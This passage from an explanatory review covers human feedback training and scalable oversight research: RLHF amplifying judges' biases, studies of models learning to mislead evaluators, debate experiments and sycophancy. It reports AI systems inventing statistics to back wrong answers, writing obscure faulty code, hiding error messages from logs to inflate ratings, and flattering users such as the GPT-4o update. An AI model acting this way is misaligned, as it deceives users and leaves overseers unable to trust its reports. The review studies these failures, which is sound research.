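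Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The exact solution to the training problem multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(lead/β), where the lead is the gap between their scores and β is again the penalty on drift. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which the model gives equally often before training, and the wrong one leads by 0.85 points because 70% of judges prefer it. If β is 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, matching the share of judges who prefer it. If β is 0.2, a weaker penalty, training amplifies the judges' preference and the model gives the wrong answer almost 99% of the time. Actual training never quite reaches the exact solution, and Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little to amplify if the model almost never gave the wrong answer before training.

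Selecting the highest-rated answers also favours those that were overrated by chance, for example because a judge was tired. A fresh set of judges would usually rate such an answer lower, but they would not catch a persuasive error, because it persuades them as well.

### An experiment on misleading answers

The arithmetic shows what could happen if persuasive errors exist and a model learns to make them during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to observe this with human evaluators. They distinguished between exploiting flaws in a reward model, which often produces text that a person can see is bad, and misleading the person.

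The study's first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A small language model chose between the correct answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after it was trained on human feedback.

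For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on people's evaluations of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

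| Task and reward | Rise in answers that judges approved | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, judges approved more of the model's answers, though the answers were hardly more correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not making less effort. The trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty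 programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's code. During training on the reading task, the software cut each passage to under 500 tokens. They estimated, with the help of GPT-4o, that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage. A model trained this way usually cannot work out the right answer and would earn no extra reward for giving it. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for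 it whether or not it was correct.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, supplied the whole passage and let the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%. They found no sign that the model was learning to score well at the expense of accuracy.

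This considerably weakens the original result, though it is less decisive than Chandna and colleagues suggest. In a further run, they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text fault. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but something else, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to that pattern. This run doesn't fit their conclusion that the two information faults fully explain the original result. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, or retrain anything on the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

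Wen's side told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often have no time to check a long source. The paper had not mentioned this. Both sides accept that training for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and Chandna and colleagues add that products trained on user feedback have already done so. The two sides disagree about how strongly ordinary training with paid judges leads models to act on that incentive. The 24.1 and 18.3 point figures are poor evidence on that question, and are better read as an example of what can happen when the reward depends on persuasiveness and is given without access to the truth.

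That condition is plausible because it resembles the position of people judging a hard-to-supervise question, but the resemblance is limited. In the faulty experiment, the system usually lacked the facts too, so it could only learn to persuade. A system that has the right answer can also score well by giving it, at least where the truth is reasonably convincing.

### Judges who see only part of the work

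Missing information can mislead even a careful, unbiased judge. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when a judge sees only part of what a system did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer and the judge reads a log of the work. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If a program does not appear in the log, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant left it alone or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure.

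Suppose the judge gives −5 to a failed installation and 0 to an untouched computer. If she sees no error message, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so she scores the log at 0.2 × −5 = −1. The assistant therefore scores four points more by hiding the error than by leaving it visible, although the computer is in the same state. The gain would disappear only if the judge were certain that a missing message meant failure. Asking 25 judges would not help, because they would all read the same log.

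In this fault, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the system scores better because judges overestimate what it did. Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which a system does a worse job to avoid being underestimated. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed report. The judge would rather not read the report, but she tends to assume that no message means the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce the report every time.

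They prove that the problem is general. If the same events always produce the same log, and training settles on behaviour that looks best to the judge but is not truly the best, then that behaviour must show at least one of the two faults when compared with the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the judge always reasons sensibly from what she sees, apart from some random error in her choices. This assumption favours human feedback training, because real judges are less reliable.

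Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for the information a judge lacks. In four small simulations, they gave the training process an exact account of what the judge believed on seeing each log. The assistant learned the best behaviour in three simulations but kept hiding errors in the fourth. There, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings could not distinguish the two cases. The judges were formulas, so the results are evidence of how the problem can arise but not of how often it does. In an older case with human judges, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, and the judges thought it was holding the ball.

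### Flattery

The best-documented error of this kind is *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If the man with the sore back writes that he is sure he can take ibuprofen with his tablets, a sycophantic system agrees even if he is wrong.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. These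 are the company's own explanations and were not tested in a controlled experiment, but OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training.

People seem to rate flattery well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. A 2025 version of the study reported that participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them as higher in quality. A user who presses thumbs-up after such a conversation gives the developer feedback in favour of more sycophancy.

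Reward models show traces of this preference. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, obtained 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of N replies produced more agreement as N grew on those questions, and less on the remaining majority.

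They also suspect, but have not tested, that the effect is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. If that person holds a false belief, a flattering answer agrees with the rater's own opinion, whereas a separate rater may not share the belief.

### Whether the ratings are to blame

Several studies from 2026 complicate this account by measuring sycophancy at each stage of training, in models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three small models: whether they drop a correct answer when the user objects, echo the user's opinions, and flatter people who ask for personal advice. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Later training on preferences raised it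 in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Different kinds of sycophancy seem to appear at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, but they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training yielded more often than the text-predicting model it was built on, and this tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports an even earlier start in one model, OLMo 3, where one measure of yielding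 rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the developers began mixing instructions into its training text.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 and found a much larger rise in sycophancy, which they reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. On factual questions, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only about three points at this stage (60.5% to 63.8%). Because the tests differ, neither figure measures sycophancy in general. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and 11 forms of objection, some quite forceful, while Yang and colleagues used open-ended questions in mathematics and medicine and a series of escalating rebuttals.

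People did not choose between the answers in most of OLMo 3's preference data. For about half of the pairs, the developers simply labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's. For most of the rest, another AI model picked the better answer. The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to a user, but the large model was 22 times as sycophantic as the small one, and its sycophancy passed to OLMo 3 anyway. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels in the first group, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate of sycophancy fell to 0.6%. AI judges also selected the preference data for Tülu 3, another model that Yang and colleagues examined.

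These studies therefore weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when people do the rating. Human approval may also have influenced the models before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that leading AI models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers used at that stage. Their one check on this, a set of human preferences from Stanford, scored lower for sycophancy than the other data, which is weak evidence against the idea. On balance, people's liking for agreement is a measurable bias that training can amplify, and is one of several sources of sycophancy.

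Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which users are wrong. A pharmacist could tell them for a question about ibuprofen, but on a question that experts get wrong, the developer would penalize replies that agree with users who are right.

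## Whether AI assistance makes human judges reliable enough

A developer who wants to stop a system from agreeing with false beliefs needs judges who can tell which beliefs are false. Where people cannot tell on their own, an AI system might help them, for example by looking up how ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets, or by pointing out when an answer omits the interaction. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight*. However, the helper is often no more trustworthy than the system it helps to check, and may be the same model.

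### How debate works

Irving and Askell built their proposal around *debate* between two AI systems, with a human judge picking the winner. Their example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The judge can't yet choose reliably between the two, so the debate continues. The Alaska side objects that her passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska side has no answer, and Bali wins.

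The judge only had to follow the point about expedited passports once somebody had made it, so she did not need to know about them beforehand. The debaters also left out most of what they could have said, such as the heat, the jet lag and the cost of the flight. Irving and Askell argue that this does little harm if the debaters are skilled, because skilled debaters pick the argument most likely to win. If the passport was the best objection to Bali and it failed, the others would probably have failed too. One short exchange can then stand in for a very large number of possible arguments. This inference fails when debaters predict badly which arguments will succeed.

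In training, one debater's gain is the other's loss, and neither is rewarded for honesty itself. Irving and Askell hope that the honest debater will win anyway, because an opponent can expose a false claim more easily than a liar can defend it. They tested this with a small game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who could not see it. The players could draw rectangles to show where an ear or a paw was, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture, until revealing one pixel settled the dispute. Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into this, because a judge could ruin the game by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might be easy for a machine.

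### The threshold hypothesis

Debate gives a judge more information, but she still decides the verdict. Irving and Askell therefore think of debate as an amplifier of the judge's existing tendencies. If she is willing to drop a prejudice once someone points it out, debate should make her fairer, since one of the debaters will usually have a reason to do so. If she likes to hear her prejudice confirmed, she will reward the debater who confirms it, and training will produce debaters who are better at confirming it. Irving and Askell suggest that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate improves judges' verdicts and below which it worsens them. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

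It would count against the hypothesis if weak judges gained as much from debate as strong ones, even against debaters who had practised winning, or if strong judges got worse. Irving and Askell mention two further possibilities. The zone between clear success and clear failure could be so wide that the idea of a threshold would be of little use to a developer. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them, and a judge's good record would then be a poor guide to her next verdict. The debaters' skill matters in any such test, because a judge who sees through a clumsy liar may still be fooled by a good one.

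In one of the researchers' informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater as the winner. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

### Asking a chatbot for help

The simplest kind of assistance is a conversation with a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a design called *sandwiching*. The researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people then use the model to do the task without consulting an expert, and the researchers compare these answers with the experts'.

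Two groups of five people each answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and then a different 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other worked on QuALITY, the reading test, with five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Reading questions |
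|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. The result comes from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group who had scored far above the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading). Such people hardly fit a test of non-experts, but excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. Participants also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and when the combined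 answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to see how people had used the model. On the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

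A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, she must know about 43% of the answers. If she gives those herself and copies the model on the remaining 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, her score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%.

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. The transcripts are also weak evidence by themselves, because a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. Still, people could have got this score without ever catching the model in a mistake. A judge who works this way will score higher as the model improves, but will still pass on every error it makes on questions outside her knowledge.

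The results on the reading questions look more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success on these questions, and few participants could have known the answers in advance. Many participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which let them check what the model said.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

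Two psychological biases could defeat human oversight that relies on AI assistance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

Recchia and colleagues first ran a smaller experiment, in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people with its help were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

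Judges had much better conditions in the main experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and revised their estimates again. Half of them also received a list of six points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

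GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without reading it. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total.

On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answers when they read them, and more confident again after doing their research. One participant reported having found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. That conclusion is sensible only if the search would probably have turned up an objection had there been one, and a non-expert with 20 minutes may miss an exception to a rule of evidence.

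A judge who weighs evidence well may still grow more confident in a particular wrong answer, but her average confidence across many wrong answers should fall as she learns more. A rise in that average means that something went wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 made its mistakes on questions where the easily found sources are misleading, and that these sources misled people in the same way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research. Either would be a problem for a developer who relies on people to check a model by searching the web.

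The research had some value, since participants moved more strongly towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were right than when they were wrong. But the list of points to check was a poor aid. Experts who reviewed the lists for the twelve wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues also tested only simple forms of help, so their result is weak evidence about debate over several rounds.

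Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 earlier experiments, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

### Debates over a hidden story

Debate adds an opponent whose job is to find objections that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) followed Irving and Askell's advice to begin with people instead of AI systems. Most of their debaters came from the New York University debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, and saw only the debaters' arguments and short extracts from the story that the software had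 marked as genuine. The judge could end the debate at any time, and each extra round carried a small penalty.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were also shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no accuracy advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

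GPT-4 seems to have been too bad at deceiving judges for the choice between debate and consultancy to matter. When it argued for a wrong answer, judges often caught the deception and chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant argued for a wrong answer. More skilled experts therefore made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, and a developer would want the pattern seen in debate as AI systems improve. Michael and colleagues also examined the debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before the honest debater could rebut a lie.

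A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help. They used the same kind of questions and again hid the story from the judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI system selected the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges were more reliable when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those.

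Picking the most persuasive of many answers made reassuring falsehoods about ibuprofen more common. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in consultancy, where more persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate. In debate, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than it helped its opponent. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference, despite Irving and Askell's experience with the misunderstood question.

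These results depend on the judge lacking information that both debaters had and being able to trust their quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that debate's advantage in earlier reading experiments weakened when the judge could see the passage herself, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding the relevant lines for her. In a debate about ibuprofen, a system could quote the leaflet to show that ibuprofen interacts with another drug, but it would have nothing comparable to quote on whether a good night's sleep is worth the risk.

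### Judges who begin with a false belief

Many judges start out sure of the wrong answer to a hard-to-supervise question, whereas nobody has a prior opinion about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The correct answers came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

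*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) went further by deliberately recruiting some people who held false beliefs. Each of the 507 participants judged one question about one of ten scientific and technological developments. About half had a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. This made them more likely to accept a false claim about a detail, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the detail in three short turns each.

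| Judges | Debate: right before, after | Consultancy: right before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

When a lone consultant in Rahman and colleagues' study argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up about half of the time. Judges made this mistake less often in debates. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

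The rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is the best evidence so far that debate can correct people who start out wrong, and Carro and colleagues obtained it without hiding a text from the judges. But 57.6% is still modest for judges who had heard a leading model argue for the truth, since the questions had two options and guessing would be right half of the time. Judges who gave up a false belief and then guessed would also account for part of the rise.

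Votes were more accurate than individual judges. When the researchers combined the verdicts of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Debate had raised the average judge's accuracy above one half, the point above which Condorcet's theorem favours larger groups, although accuracy on some questions may have stayed below it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

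These experiments give little support to the idea that debate makes judges worse if they start at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics gained 7.0 points and the other judges 6.9. But holding a false belief is different from being bad at weighing arguments, and neither team sorted its judges by how well they weigh arguments. No one had trained the debaters to persuade these particular judges either, as a developer would in practice. The threshold hypothesis is about debaters at their most persuasive, so these experiments do not settle it.

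Carro and colleagues found something closer to amplification when they replaced the people with AI judges and instructed the judges to hold true or false beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An AI judge that keeps its assigned belief may only be following instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how stubbornly people hold their beliefs. They do suggest that a method that helps people may not help the AI judges that developers increasingly use in their place.

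### What assistance has to beat

All four teams compared debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case of human feedback training, in which a system has learned to argue well for anything. It also keeps the comparison even, since one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer. But a judge who trusts such a consultant completely will be right only 50% of the time, so almost any useful information will improve on that.

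Judges find it much harder to beat a model that gives them its own best answer, an arrangement called *open consultancy*. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, always trusting the open consultant would have given 75% accuracy, and people with help scored lower. Khan and colleagues report that an AI judge that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time on questions like those in the reading experiments. Someone who adopted its answers would have done better than the 88% that people achieved by judging debates. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

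This is a demanding standard, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, so a judge who accepts all its answers is also right 90% of the time. Another judge, with AI help, catches half of the model's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of its right ones. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. If she rejected 6% of the right answers, her accuracy would fall to 89.6%, and she would look worse than the judge who accepts everything.

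The second judge, whose false positive rate is 50%, would however be far more valuable for training than the judge who accepts everything. That judge has a false positive rate of 100%, and her verdicts cannot teach a system anything because she rewards every answer equally. Accuracy alone can therefore make deference look better than it is, so an experiment should also report how many wrong answers the judges accept.

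Elasky and colleagues did both, using only AI systems. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic then either agrees or disagrees, so neither model has to argue for something it rejects. A weaker model judges the solution. The researchers compared this method with open consultancy for five combinations of models. In three, the critic clearly improved the weaker model's verdicts, and the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

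The critic helped when it was better than the AI judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the AI judge checked its objections. When the critic didn't help, the AI judge tended to summarise the objection and accept it as evidence without checking it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and programs and puzzles are easy to check by human standards. Still, the finding that the judge must check objections is consistent with what went wrong in Recchia and colleagues' study, where people with a list of things to check often failed to find the flaw.

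### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

A developer can also ask people about only some questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for questions on which people are still better than an AI judge. *Complementarity* means that people and AI together do better than either could alone. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies and asked whether each was factually accurate, using the verdicts of especially careful human judges as ground truth.

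Their AI judge searched the web and evaluated each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Ordinary human judges were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI judge's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI judge raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

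Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Only showing them the search results and the quotations the AI judge had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, reliably improved their accuracy. With this evidence, individuals were right 79.3% of the time where the AI judge had been right, up from 71.3% without help, and they did no worse where it had been wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time where it was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. A single exchange of opposing arguments had no clear effect. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from people who had seen only the evidence.

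The gain did not last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of judges, practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI judge's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who measures the value of an aid only once may therefore keep using it after it has started to reduce accuracy.

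This method also depends on the AI judge being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The published figures imply that it made about 125 mistakes among the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident. People never saw those sentences, so better human judges could not have corrected these mistakes, which make up roughly three quarters of the errors remaining in even the best version of the system.

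### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A more basic problem appeared in early trials of debate with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no remedy for it.

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so she knows there must be an error, but she can't tell where it is, and the dishonest debater may not know either. The rules require the honest debater to challenge one step. If she picks at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge checks a sound step, finds nothing wrong with it and believes the dishonest debater.

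Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every detail of their arguments, but often this is impossible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument may be short enough for an AI system to check but too long for even that system to write out in full for a person. Debate is attractive because the judge follows only one path through such an argument, but this also lets obfuscation work, since the flaw is probably on another path.

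Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each one and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

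In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the prover cannot locate the error either, it cannot show that any one of these figures is far off. Yet if the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 are true would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, which is too low to support the conclusion. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without knowing where it fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing.

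However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. A sound proof with 100 steps may depend on every step, so small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn the conclusion. For example, someone defending a computer program could offer many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them would not overturn the conclusion. If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the judge will reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety.

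Stability proved hard to define correctly. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. Nobody has yet tested the theorem in the kind of trial with human debaters that exposed the original problem. The theorem also assumes that the person answers the simplest questions correctly. In the debate about the man with the sore back, one of those questions might be whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and a judge who shares the popular belief that it is harmless would get it wrong.

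## How an AI system can represent its own uncertainty

Irving and Askell's other remedy for unreliable judges, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, relies on the AI system to detect when it might be wrong. They count a system as aligned if it identifies where it is uncertain and chooses actions that work however that uncertainty is resolved. Such a system needs a good estimate of its own chance of error, even though it can leave some questions unanswered. If that estimate comes from the same judges as the answers, it can be wrong for the same reasons.

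### Truth, approval and the reliability of judges

Suppose a system tells the man with the sore back that he can safely take ibuprofen with his tablets. The system can be uncertain whether that answer is true, whether judges would approve it, and whether judges who approve answers of this kind are usually right. One percentage cannot express all three uncertainties. For example, the system might have good reason to put the chance that the answer is true at 20% but, because people like reassurance, the chance that a judge approves it at 80%.

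A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. Checking this requires knowing which claims are true, but training on human feedback provides only judges' choices. Suppose that judges approve short, reassuring answers about painkillers 70% of the time, but only 30% of these answers are right. A system that has learned to predict the judges perfectly will report 70%. That figure is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of approval but 40 points too high as the chance that the answer is true, and collecting more judgements would only reinforce the error.

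Today's language models have learned from pharmacology textbooks and automatic checks as well as from human judgements, so they may contain better evidence about ibuprofen than their judges have. Irving and Askell's warning that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best is therefore too strong for these models. But when the evidence conflicts with the judges' opinion, training on approval rewards the model for agreeing with the judges.

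### Correcting for judges' mistakes

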